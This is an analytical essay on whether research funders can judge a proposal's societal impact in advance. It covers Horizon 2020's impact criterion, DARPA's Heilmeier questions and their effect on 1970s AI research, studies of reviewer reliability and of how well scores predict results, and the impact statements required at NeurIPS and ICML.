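Impact counted for a third of the marks in the Societal Challenges, the part of Horizon 2020 aimed at problems such as health and climate. De Jong and Muhonen, in *Who benefits from ex ante societal impact evaluation*, describe it as determining a third of a project's success, but its actual influence depends on how much the scores vary. Impact would decide nearly everything if strong proposals all got about 4.5 for excellence and anything from 3 to 5 for impact, and nothing if they all got 4.5 for impact. Measuring its influence would require comparing how far the scores on each criterion vary among proposals near the cut-off.

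### Who can write a good impact section?

De Jong and Muhonen compared how well prepared social science and humanities researchers in different European countries were to deal with societal impact. In a post about the study, LSE's *Ahead of the game* (2019), they argued that the impact criterion is an additional hurdle for scholars from "widening" countries, the EU's name for members that win relatively little of its research money. They advised these scholars to seek out partners and learn how they like to work, and suggested reading the UK's REF case studies for ideas and "a vocabulary with which to talk about impact".

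The advice covers two disadvantages. Scholars with no contacts in ministries or charities may be less likely to produce a benefit, in which case a low score would be fair. But others have the contacts and lack only the vocabulary, so they lose marks for something that makes no difference to society. British researchers wrote their case studies after a decade of official pressure to write about impact, and researchers elsewhere may not have had that practice.

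This makes unequal scoring plausible, but we can't tell from a gap in preparation how many grants anyone lost because of it. Researchers from widening countries may also have smaller laboratories, fewer partners abroad and less experience of EU rules, all of which could lower their scores on the other two criteria. The Commission could separate these effects by comparing countries' scores on each criterion. If widening countries fell further behind on impact than on excellence, there would be much stronger evidence that the impact section puts them at an extra disadvantage.

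Applicants can buy some of the skill they lack. Consultancies across Europe sell help with Horizon proposals, and the impact section is an obvious part to hand over because a professional writer can learn its format once and reuse it. It is hard to say how much consultancies help, even when they advertise a success rate. Their clients may win more often because the consultant wrote well, because they could afford other support too, or because consultants turn down weak projects. AI writing tools should make the service cheaper, which may narrow the gap in vocabulary but won't supply the partners some applicants lack.

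### What the Commission has learned

The European Commission evaluates its programmes in detail but has found it difficult to establish what the Societal Challenges achieved. It has acknowledged deficiencies in its monitoring of them, and says that contributions to problems of this size, which applicants had to describe before their projects started, need longer to appear.

An evaluation of a whole programme also can't show whether the impact score was a good way to pick projects. To find out, the Commission would have to check whether projects that scored 5 for impact later produced more benefit than projects that scored 3.5. It holds both the scores and the final reports, so it is better placed to do this than almost any other funder.

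In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of €175 billion and close links to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The European Parliament and the member states decide the final version. The links to the fund would probably change which benefits applicants have to describe more than how reviewers score them. For example, a team working on floods might have to write about the market for sensors.

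### Two designs compared

The Australian test considerably changed the wording of statements but hardly changed which projects won funding. Officials made hundreds of statements plainer, usually after reviewers had judged the science. Sheil and colleagues list about 30 refusals, while the ARC funded more than 29,000 projects between 2004 and 2024, or roughly one refusal for every thousand funded projects. Only six of those refusals came after the test began and were unrelated to security, and the reported reason for those six was value for money.

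A minister's veto can still do damage that this ratio doesn't measure. Humanities researchers couldn't know which topics a minister would dislike, and may have avoided some of them. Reviewers whose work was overruled had less reason to volunteer again.

In the EU, every proposal that faces the criterion can gain or lose from its impact score, and applicants know the rules in advance. They therefore have a reason to find partners early and think through who would use the results, which the Australian test barely rewards, but they have an equally good reason to hire a writer. The European system has attracted much less outrage, perhaps because a team that loses by half a point blames its proposal or its reviewers, while a team that loses to a veto can blame the person who issued it.

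## Do the Heilmeier questions work better in mission-driven agencies?

The Heilmeier questions probably work better than impact statements, but mostly because the person asking them at DARPA, the US defence research agency, has money to spend on a particular goal and can refuse to spend it. One director used the same authority to redirect much of American AI research in 1975, and his later recollections of it differed greatly from the researchers'.

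### The eight questions

George Heilmeier ran DARPA in the mid-1970s. Heilmeier (2007) recalled in an interview that he and his staff used to criticise each other's projects, and agreed to turn their questions into a routine they called "the Catechism". According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses the questions to think through every programme it considers.

The table gives them in shortened form, with answers for an invented project.

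| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? | Find living people under a collapsed building within an hour |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Rescuers use dogs, which tire, and microphones, which need silence |
| What is new, and why should it work? | A drone will carry a radar that senses a breathing chest, which already works through a brick wall |
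| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Rescue teams, who could dig in the right place first |
| What are the risks? | Wet concrete may block the signal, or the drone's vibration may hide it |
| How much will it cost? | $6 million |
| How long will it take? | Three years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | After one year, a radar on a tripod finds eight of ten breathing dummies under two metres of wet rubble. After three, a fire crew does the same with the drone |

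Only the fourth question is about impact. In the version Heilmeier remembered, the question was what difference the project would make "to national security" if it succeeded "beyond your wildest dreams". Unlike applicants to NSF, who have to guess which benefits reviewers will care about, people answering this question know which benefit matters. They are also told to assume success, so they can describe a large benefit without pretending that it is likely, and they address the odds separately under the third and fifth questions. Impact statements usually combine the size of a benefit with its likelihood, which is partly why Australia had to change "will" to "could".

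The exams are the other big difference, because anyone can check the result by counting the dummies. An applicant might claim in an impact statement that the radar will save lives, but nobody could check that before the grant ended.

Several newer agencies have copied DARPA. Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* describes two of them: IARPA, founded for intelligence in 2007, and ARPA-E, founded for energy in 2009. ARPA-H, which funds health research, tells its officials to use the Heilmeier questions to decide which risks are worth taking, according to the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024). The Learning Agency, which runs an online forum for people who work on such agencies, says some of these people want to update the questions.

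### A manager instead of a panel

The last step before DARPA funds a project is an order that the director must sign. Some earlier directors had stopped reading the orders. Heilmeier read every one, wrote comments and walked to the sender's office to argue. He agreed that a proposal could still arrive in the morning and be funded that afternoon.

In a conversation like that, the manager can ask follow-up questions. If the radar team says rescuers would want the device, the manager can ask which rescuers, and whether they would trust a drone over a dog. A grant panel usually has only a fixed text and can't ask the applicant to clarify a vague sentence. When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, Heilmeier didn't remember and said it would be better to ask how many had changed.

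The manager also keeps some control after the award. If the radar finds two dummies out of ten, the manager can stop the project and spend the remaining money on something else. By contrast, NSF did little to hold researchers to their broader-impacts plans, and a UK applicant with a poor plan could simply rewrite it.

Suppose a manager has $60 million for projects like the radar. Each costs $2 million up to the first exam and $4 million after it, and one in four would eventually work. Assume the exam stops every project that wouldn't work, but also some that would.

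| Share of workable projects that pass the exam | Average cost per project | Projects started | Projects that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exam, all projects run to the end | $6 million | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100% | $3 million | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | $2.5 million | 24 | 3 |
| 25% | $2.25 million | 27 | 1.7 |

A perfect exam doubles the number of successes. An exam that stops half of the workable projects still helps a little, but if it passes fewer than 40% of them, the manager would do better without it.

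Writing a good exam is fairly easy for a radar but much harder for basic research, where nobody is sure what early progress looks like. Les Earnest, who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, says in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". An early exam in such a field could easily fall below the 40% line.

The gain in the table comes from the power to stop projects, so a grant panel that asked all eight questions but let every project run to the end would get none of it.

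### What Heilmeier asked the AI researchers

Most federal support for AI research in the United States came from DARPA and other defence bodies, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A policy change at DARPA could therefore affect the whole field.

For years, DARPA officials had shielded researchers from questions about usefulness. The Mansfield Amendment required defence research to be relevant to military needs, so the agency's computing office stressed possible impact over theory when it described AI to Congress. Nilsson (2009), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, quotes Larry Roberts, who ran the office, as saying that it "could always find a way to defend computer science". Roberts didn't think he had dropped any projects because of the amendment, though he did have to add more development work. Much of the office's response was to relabel research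 on the researchers' behalf.

J. C. R. Licklider was running the agency's computing office when Heilmeier became director. In *Easter Message*, Licklider (1975) warned researchers that a new director would naturally ask what national defence had gained from the more than $50 million the agency had spent on basic AI research over more than ten years. Most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Licklider's office could point to programs that matched human experts at some tasks, and to AI's part in developing time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. But administrators wanted to know what intelligent weapons the research had produced.

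Licklider thought it obvious that computers able to understand speech would transform the armed forces. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed them and would pay for them now. His list of useful jobs for the office included reading Morse code through noise, picking out key words in speech and helping with sonar. Licklider's list included conversing with computers in natural speech and interpreting photographs automatically. The two lists covered similar subjects, but Heilmeier's items were much closer to what the field could deliver.

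Heilmeier required most DARPA-funded AI research to start testing what the field could already do for defence, and he told Licklider to ask other agencies, such as NSF, to pay for more of the basic work. The total AI budget would stay the same for the time being, but it now had to cover applications too.

### How the researchers answered

That April the leading laboratories drafted a "roadmap" of AI's achievements, goals and uses for a meeting in Washington. *A Look up the Road to AI* (Earnest, Winston, Nilsson and colleagues, 1975) collects their replies, which are more candid than most impact statements. Patrick Winston of MIT wrote that machine vision needed basic work "before we can promise much". He preferred to offer help with large databases, where the field could "put up or shut up" at less risk. Nils Nilsson of SRI, who later wrote the history quoted above, told the funder he couldn't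 bring himself to write "the usual trite-isms" again.

The replies also contain good objections to the questions. Earnest pointed out that users describe their needs in terms of the technology they already have, so a funder that starts from those needs will miss what new technology makes possible. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon found it easier to name promising directions than specific goals. They agreed that a target such as expert chess makes success easy to judge, but said that judging work by such a target leaves out what researchers learn from a system that fails. They also noted that general ideas from AI, such as a flexible way of storing lists in computer memory, had been at least as useful as any particular program.

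Saul Amarel of Rutgers, however, thought that real problems would "invigorate" AI and lead it to interesting questions, as long as an expert in the application area stayed closely involved. Licklider, who opposed much of the new policy, admitted that his office had always had weak ties to the department it served, and that the science couldn't thrive while "playing so much to itself".

Newell (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, described a meeting at which Heilmeier lectured the researchers for several hours and "totally cowed the community". Newell remembered nobody arguing back, though the interviewer had heard from others that some people did, perhaps at another meeting. Newell also said that Heilmeier forced Licklider out and chose a successor without consulting the field, but he didn't consider Heilmeier implacably hostile to AI.

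By Heilmeier's account, the researchers at first told him that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money, which they expected without writing proper proposals or reports. He recalled a bargain in which he gave them near-term problems and agreed to keep funding basic work. University teams became "reasonably successful" at recognising individual Morse operators by their touch on the key and at picking out submarines from sonar traces.

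Licklider's message is the best evidence here because he wrote it at the time. It supports parts of both accounts. The AI budget survived, as Heilmeier said, but the researchers had little choice about the terms.

### What the field lost and gained

Nilsson asked in 1975 whether it made sense to turn centres of excellence into "routine applications houses". Nobody can say which discoveries the new policy prevented, if any. Heilmeier wasn't the only cause of the change, since Telepolis describes him as continuing a move away from basic research that began before he arrived.

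Basic research on computer vision survived DARPA's demand for military applications. The officer in charge needed a name that made continuing work look new, and a researcher suggested "image understanding" because the agency already had a programme called speech understanding. Nilsson (2009) reports that DARPA wanted systems that the armed forces could use. At a workshop in March 1975, Licklider said that the programme had to show after five years that it had solved an important defence problem. The programme began in 1976 and funded both practical work on automatic map-making and basic theories of how to recover three-dimensional shape from a flat picture. DARPA kept it going until about 2001, partly because officials thought the demonstrations had military potential. The Heilmeier questions thus seem to have pushed researchers towards applications without ending the basic research, though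 a manager who strictly enforced the five-year deadline might have ended it.

Heilmeier later said he had been so focused on a few large projects that he might have neglected other things, such as computer science, where people still had inventions to make and progress took longer. He had told AI researchers that he cared about what they could do now, "not 20 years from now", but one of his own examples counts against that rule. One of his favourite projects aimed to let a commander ask a computer a question and get a quick answer from its databases. It didn't deliver while he was director, and nobody knew how to build it. He believed it had led to search engines 20 years later.

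### Is it the questions or the agency?

Heilmeier was proudest of the first stealth aircraft project, which suited his questions well. The team had a clear principle of giving up some flying performance to make the aircraft hard to see on radar. It avoided inventing anything it could borrow, and took the flight controls from an F-16 fighter. It aimed to fly the aircraft within two years.

But good answers weren't enough to get it built. The Air Force refused to help until Heilmeier persuaded its chief of staff, who ordered a reluctant general to cooperate. When DARPA needed a particular naval officer to run its submarine programme and the Navy refused to release him, the Secretary of Defense got him transferred. A university researcher with an excellent impact statement can't get senior officials to intervene like this.

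When the interviewer asked for the key to DARPA's success, Heilmeier named good people, ideas, flexibility and resources, and then added luck. He didn't mention the questions. Newell also stressed people. He said researchers had accepted decisions from the early heads of the computing office because those heads were scientists of the same standing, whose taste in research they could trust.

Studies of ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, have the same difficulty separating causes. In 2017 the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* found no sign that the agency was failing, but said it was too early to expect its technologies to have transformed the energy market. Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups patented clearly more than every comparison group. They also did better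 in business than rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups.

That is encouraging evidence about invention but weaker evidence about benefits to society, which depend on somebody selling and using the technology. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. Even if the agency caused the whole difference in patents, the reason could just as well be its money or staff as its questions.

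Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, tried to define what makes agencies of this kind distinctive. They named flexible administration and programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They thought the model suited research with a defined mission, on young technologies with much room to improve, in areas where the existing system leaves good ideas undeveloped. The rescue radar fits that description, but most NSF-funded research has no such mission.

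No study appears to have tested the questions separately from the agencies that use them. DARPA would find such a test hard to run because it has relatively few programmes. NSF, however, could ask a random sample of applicants to answer the eight questions instead of writing the usual Broader Impacts section, then compare how specific the two sets of answers were and how well reviewers agreed about them. If the answers were no better than ordinary impact statements, that would suggest that the questions work only when a manager supports their use.

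## Can impact be predicted before the research is done?

Reviewers can predict scientific results somewhat better than chance, but nobody seems to have measured how well they predict benefits to society. There is more evidence about whether reviewers agree with one another than about whether their scores predict scientific results. Agreement matters because a score that depends mainly on who read the proposal can't predict much.

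### Do reviewers agree?

The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Reliability is 1 when every reviewer gives a proposal the same score, and 0 when the scores contain no information about which proposals are better.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about quality, in either the scores or the written critiques, and the result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score.

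This result is less damning than it sounds because NIH had funded all 25 applications, some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications from the full range of quality. They estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of applications, the estimate fell to zero. Reviewers could tell weak applications from strong ones but couldn't consistently rank the strong ones.

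*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases among the poorer applications, but only 33–35% among the best.

Some criteria are harder to judge reliably than others. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. For the "Overall Impact" score, which at NIH is mainly a judgement of scientific merit, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. For "Significance", arguably the criterion closest to an impact statement, reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, so reliability is probably higher in a normal pool of applicants.

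*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviews of an application. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although the team had expected them to disagree less. Reviewers' stable habits, such as always marking harshly, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training individual reviewers would probably not help much.

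*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU fellowship scheme, reports very high agreement among reviewers. This may be partly because scores can be close together without being reliable. If reviewers give nearly every proposal between 85 and 95 out of 100, their scores will seldom be far apart, but they may still rank the proposals in quite different orders. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its scores covered a narrow range.

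Discussion doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Carnes and Pier's slides on the mock NIH panels, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

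Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, provide a way to convert reliability into wrong decisions. Suppose a funder supports the top-scoring fifth of proposals. The method gives the following shares of funded proposals that really belong in the top fifth:

| Reliability of the average score | Funded proposals that belong in the top fifth |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 20% |
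| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.61 | 63% |

These are best-case figures because they assume that the average of many reviewers would be correct. Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong.

### How reviewers judge impact

Reviewers may share the same errors when they judge impact statements. Ma, Luo and colleagues, in *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals*, analysed what reviewers wrote about impact in postal reviews for Science Foundation Ireland's Investigators Programme in 2016. The reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, particularly commercial ones. They also wrote in more concrete detail about the process of achieving impact than about the outcomes.

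The study describes what reviewers paid attention to but doesn't test whether they were right. A shared preference for quick commercial benefits would be harder to correct than ordinary disagreement, because averaging scores can offset reviewers who are too generous or too harsh, but not an error they all make. If they all undervalue a benefit that will take 20 years, adding reviewers makes the funder more confident in a score that is still too low.

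The greater detail about process is more encouraging, since partners, timetables and budgets are the parts of a statement that reviewers can check.

For *Variability and negligence*, Oxley and Gulbrandsen (2025) observed review panels at five funding organisations and interviewed panellists. Panels gave impact little weight, and their judgements varied substantially, unless the competition had a separate impact criterion with a clear weight and the panel scored it together in a highly structured discussion. If the aim is consistency, this supports the EU's firm approach over NSF's soft one. The mock NIH panels are a reason for caution, though, because a panel that scores together may reach a consensus that depends on who is on it.

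### Do scores predict scientific results?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) linked review scores to later results for more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, led to about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The largest difference was in the most-cited 0.1% of papers, where they produced 22% fewer. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

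Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and were much more pessimistic. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a highly cited grant was compared with a less cited one, the highly cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

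The two results are compatible because a group of grants can do 15% better on average while individual grants vary so much that the score is little help in predicting how any one of them will do. The typical grant in the data led to 116 citations, but a few very successful ones pulled the average up to 291.

Looking only at funded projects also weakens a correlation. Among all applicants, reviewers may be comparing excellent proposals with hopeless ones. Among the winners, the scores are close together, while luck in the laboratory varies as much as before. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among funded projects divided by the spread among all applicants, then:

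correlation among funded projects = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For the top fifth of a bell curve, u is about 0.47, so a correlation of 0.30 among all applicants would shrink to 0.15 among the funded ones. Fang and colleagues' data imply a correlation of about 0.09, which would be about 0.19 across all applicants. That estimate is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have done.

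Funders can also distort the comparison by making exceptions. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and these did better than expected from their scores. NIH staff presumably saw something in them that the reviewers missed. Anyone who looked only at those grants might wrongly conclude that bad scores predict good research.

Other studies have the same limitation. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations* started with 2,063 applications to a biomedical funder but could follow only the 227 that were funded.

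Correcting for the missing applicants makes reviewers look better, but it doesn't solve the practical problem Fang and colleagues raise. A funder that can afford one proposal in ten has to choose among strong proposals, where scores help least. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20%, and that the funder then choose among those at random or according to its priorities. This seems sensible where reviewers can't distinguish between the finalists, though it would discard some information about the highest-rated proposals, since grants in the best two percentiles earned significantly more citations than the rest.

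### Do scores predict benefits to society?

No published study appears to have compared reviewers' impact scores with what the projects later did for society. Li and Agha's finding on patents is probably the closest, but those reviewers were judging scientific merit, and many patents never lead to a useful product. The comparison is difficult partly because benefits to society are hard to measure. NSF's *Evaluation and Assessment* page lists a March 2026 review of rigorous methods for estimating the economic impact of its funding, and that review might eventually help.

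The European Research Council (ERC) does not ask applicants for an impact statement, but it reviews completed projects and considers whether they have benefited society. Any benefits it finds come from research it chose without an impact forecast, which is indirect evidence that applicants do not need to plan for impact in order to have any.

It doesn't show that forecasts are useless. Suppose a review finds that 100 out of 200 completed projects have benefited society. Suppose also that, before the projects began, somebody had secretly rated half of them as likely to have an impact and half as unlikely. The same total could hide very different results:

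| Quality of the forecast | Benefited, out of 100 rated likely | Benefited, out of 100 rated unlikely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weak | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Strong | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The ERC could have picked many more useful projects with a strong forecast, but would have gained nothing by asking for a useless one. The total of 100 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how well impact can be predicted.

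Comparing the ERC's total with another funder's would be inconclusive. ERC grants are large and go to very successful scientists, whose work might benefit society more often under any rules. The two funders might also count different things as benefits. An assessor who counts any contact with a company will find far more impact than one who counts only products that reach the market.

The ERC could run a good test of whether impact is predictable by having a separate group score its proposals for potential impact, hiding the scores from the people who choose the winners, and comparing them with the results ten years later. Two hundred projects would be just about enough to distinguish weak forecasts from ones no better than chance. Because the scores wouldn't affect funding, applicants would have no reason to inflate their claims, and the funded projects would include many that the forecasters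 had rated poorly. The ERC would still not learn what impact the rejected projects would have had.

### What is a weak forecast worth?

Even a poor forecast can be useful to a funder that rejects most of its applicants. Suppose it funds the top-scoring 100 of 500 proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, the winners' average score is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores correlate with true impact at r, the winners' average impact is:

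1.4 × r standard deviations above the mean

The expected gain over a lottery is 0.28 standard deviations per project at r = 0.2 and 0.70 at r = 0.5. If the average proposal would produce £1 million of benefit, with a standard deviation of £1 million, a lottery would produce £100 million from 100 projects. The weaker forecast would produce £128 million and the stronger one £170 million. Even the weaker forecast's extra £28 million would cover the cost of a lot of paperwork. Real benefits are much more uneven than a bell curve, so most of the gain would probably come from a handful of projects, and a funder could easily miss them in any one year.

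Most funders already score scientific merit, however, so the useful comparison is between using that score alone and combining it with an impact score. Suppose the merit score correlates with benefits to society at 0.3, perhaps because well-designed research is more likely to produce something people can use. Projects chosen on merit alone then have an average benefit 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. The next table shows what happens if the funder adds an impact score with equal weight.

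| Correlation of the impact score with true benefit | Average benefit if the two scores are unrelated | Average benefit if the two scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Anything below 0.42 is worse than ignoring impact statements altogether, even for a funder that cares only about benefits to society. A poor impact score does harm because it pushes out some of the information in the science score. It does more harm when the two scores overlap, as they would if reviewers gave high impact marks to any proposal they liked. In general, if c is the correlation between the two scores, equal weighting helps only when:

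impact score's correlation with benefit > science score's correlation with benefit × (√(2 + 2c) − 1)

In this example, the impact score needs a correlation above 0.12 if the scores are unrelated, and above 0.22 if they correlate at 0.5.

The funder can avoid most of the harm from a weakly predictive impact score by giving it little weight. If the score correlates with benefit at only 0.05 and is unrelated to the science score, its best weight is a sixth of the science score's. The average benefit then rises from 0.42 to 0.43, which is hardly worth asking applicants to write two pages. But no funder knows how well its impact scores correlate with benefit, so Horizon Europe's equal weights may be about right or much too high.

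Funders that also want good science face another problem. If the impact score is unrelated to scientific results, weighting it equally reduces the scientific gain from selection by 29%. A funder might reasonably accept that loss for a large increase in social benefit, but not for a move from 0.42 to 0.40.

Inflated claims make all of this worse, because reviewers who can't tell which applicants have exaggerated most will partly be rewarding nerve.

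### Is it better to wait?

Assessing impact after the research is done removes the largest source of error, because people then know whether the research worked and whether anyone used it. It introduces other errors, including the REF's problems with attribution. Assessors may also want to find favourable results. According to *Exploring the degree of delegated authority for the peer review*, REF panellists strongly believed before they started that the results must "showcase" the value of British research to protect its public funding.

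The delay before benefits appear is harder to deal with. Suppose that half of all the benefits that a group of projects will ever produce appear within 15 years, half of the remainder in the next 15, and so on. An evaluator would then see:

| Years after the research | Share of eventual benefits visible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 30 | 75% |

An evaluation after five years would miss nearly four-fifths of the benefits. It would also favour the quick results that the Irish reviewers preferred, because an evaluator could see those by then. Waiting 30 years would be much fairer, but many of the researchers would have retired and the funder would probably have changed its rules several times.

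The right time to assess depends on what the assessment is for. A government that wants to know whether research pays can wait and study old grants. A funder deciding who gets money next year can use past impact only as a clue to future impact, so it is making a forecast after all. Suppose its retrospective scores correlate with true past impact at 0.8, which would be very good, and a team's past impact correlates with its future impact at 0.3. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to what happens next, the scores predict future impact at only:

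0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

A forecast based on the proposal wouldn't have to be very accurate to beat one based on the applicant's track record, and it would give a chance to new researchers who have no record.

However, mistaken forecasts do more lasting damage than mistaken assessments of finished research. LSE's *Future impact* (2020) suggests that assessment before the research does more to steer science than assessment afterwards, because it determines who gets to do the work. When an assessor grades a finished project too low, people can still use the results or revise the grade, but if a reviewer wrongly rejects a proposal, nobody will find out what it would have achieved unless another funder pays for it.

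## What happened when AI conferences required impact statements?

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring impact statements in 2020. Most AI researchers complied, but they usually wrote one short paragraph and had little reason to write more. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist a year later. The case is useful here because AI researchers wrote the statements and anyone can read them, whereas funders keep most proposals private.

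Unlike a funder, a conference decides whether to publish research that is usually already finished. NeurIPS also asked authors to discuss harms, while funders mostly ask about benefits, so authors were mainly tempted to play down harms rather than to inflate benefits.

### The 2020 rule

In its call for papers, which Ofer quoted on the forum LessWrong, NeurIPS told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". They had to put the statement in a separate section, which didn't count towards the page limit. If their work was very theoretical, they could write that a statement was not applicable. Reviewers could flag a worrying paper for a team of ethics experts to read, but NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements.

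*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) predicted that researchers would spend their time on their papers rather than their impact statements if the statements hardly affected acceptance. It also criticised the conference organisers for not explaining what the statements were for. The purpose could have been to identify unethical research, to anticipate the effects of research or just to make people think, and a researcher would write something different for each.

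### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length |
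|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

The team treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which authors had opted out. They found 74 of these ambiguous. The overall opt-out rate would be 11% if all the ambiguous statements counted as opt-outs and 7% if none did, so the labelling makes little difference.

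Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. The other quarter used the exemption, apparently without much fear of rejection. UK grant applicants had a similar option but worried that using it would cost them funding. Researchers seem more willing to admit that they see no impact when they risk little by doing so.

A statement's length is a poor guide to its quality. Ashurst and colleagues compared how much authors discussed benefits and harms by counting synonyms for "positive" and "negative", which appeared 4.6 and 3.6 times per statement, respectively. They called this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any such word.

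Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% effects on labour. Some authors left out harms or denied that there were any, and some discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors may have confused the statement with the impact sections of grant applications, where researchers are used to promoting their work. They also cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half spent less than one. But 16% asked somebody else for help, and some supporters of the rule said that thinking about impact was the most valuable part.

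### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS's 2021 programme chairs explained the change in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The new checklist covered limitations, reproducibility and research ethics as well as harms to society. Authors could answer "no" to a question without risking rejection for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms.

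Authors no longer needed a separate section, but anything they wrote about harms now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss societal impacts. Authors could instead use it for another experiment, which would probably do more to get the paper accepted. Dropping the separate section requirement also made it harder to study what authors wrote about impacts, because they could now put it anywhere in the paper.

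NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and rejects papers without review if it is missing, but does not require a "broader impacts" section. In its guidelines, NeurIPS tells authors to point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful use. For example, a team that improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but a team with a general method for training neural networks does not need to.

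This spares theorists from pointless speculation, but it also gives everyone a ready-made answer. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theory paper, said its authors knew of no "direct path" to a specific impact, which is quite plausible. *ImmuVis* (2026), which presents a model for analysing biomedical images, answered "Yes" to the question of whether it discussed both positive and negative impacts, then said its authors foresaw no direct negative ones. They had noted that doctors might one day use the model in diagnosis, and that its uncertainty estimates would be a safeguard. So they had presumably thought about wrong diagnoses, but a reader couldn't tell that from the "Yes".

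### A standard sentence at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept the separate statement. It already had one in 2024, and its rule for 2026 is much like the one NeurIPS dropped. The statement goes at the end of the paper and doesn't count toward the page limit. Only position papers, which argue for a point of view, are exempt, because ICML expects the papers themselves to explain the impact.

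ICML differs mainly in supplying a text that authors may copy if their work has only the well-known consequences of progress in machine learning. They can write that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages them to consider whether to write more, and warns that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

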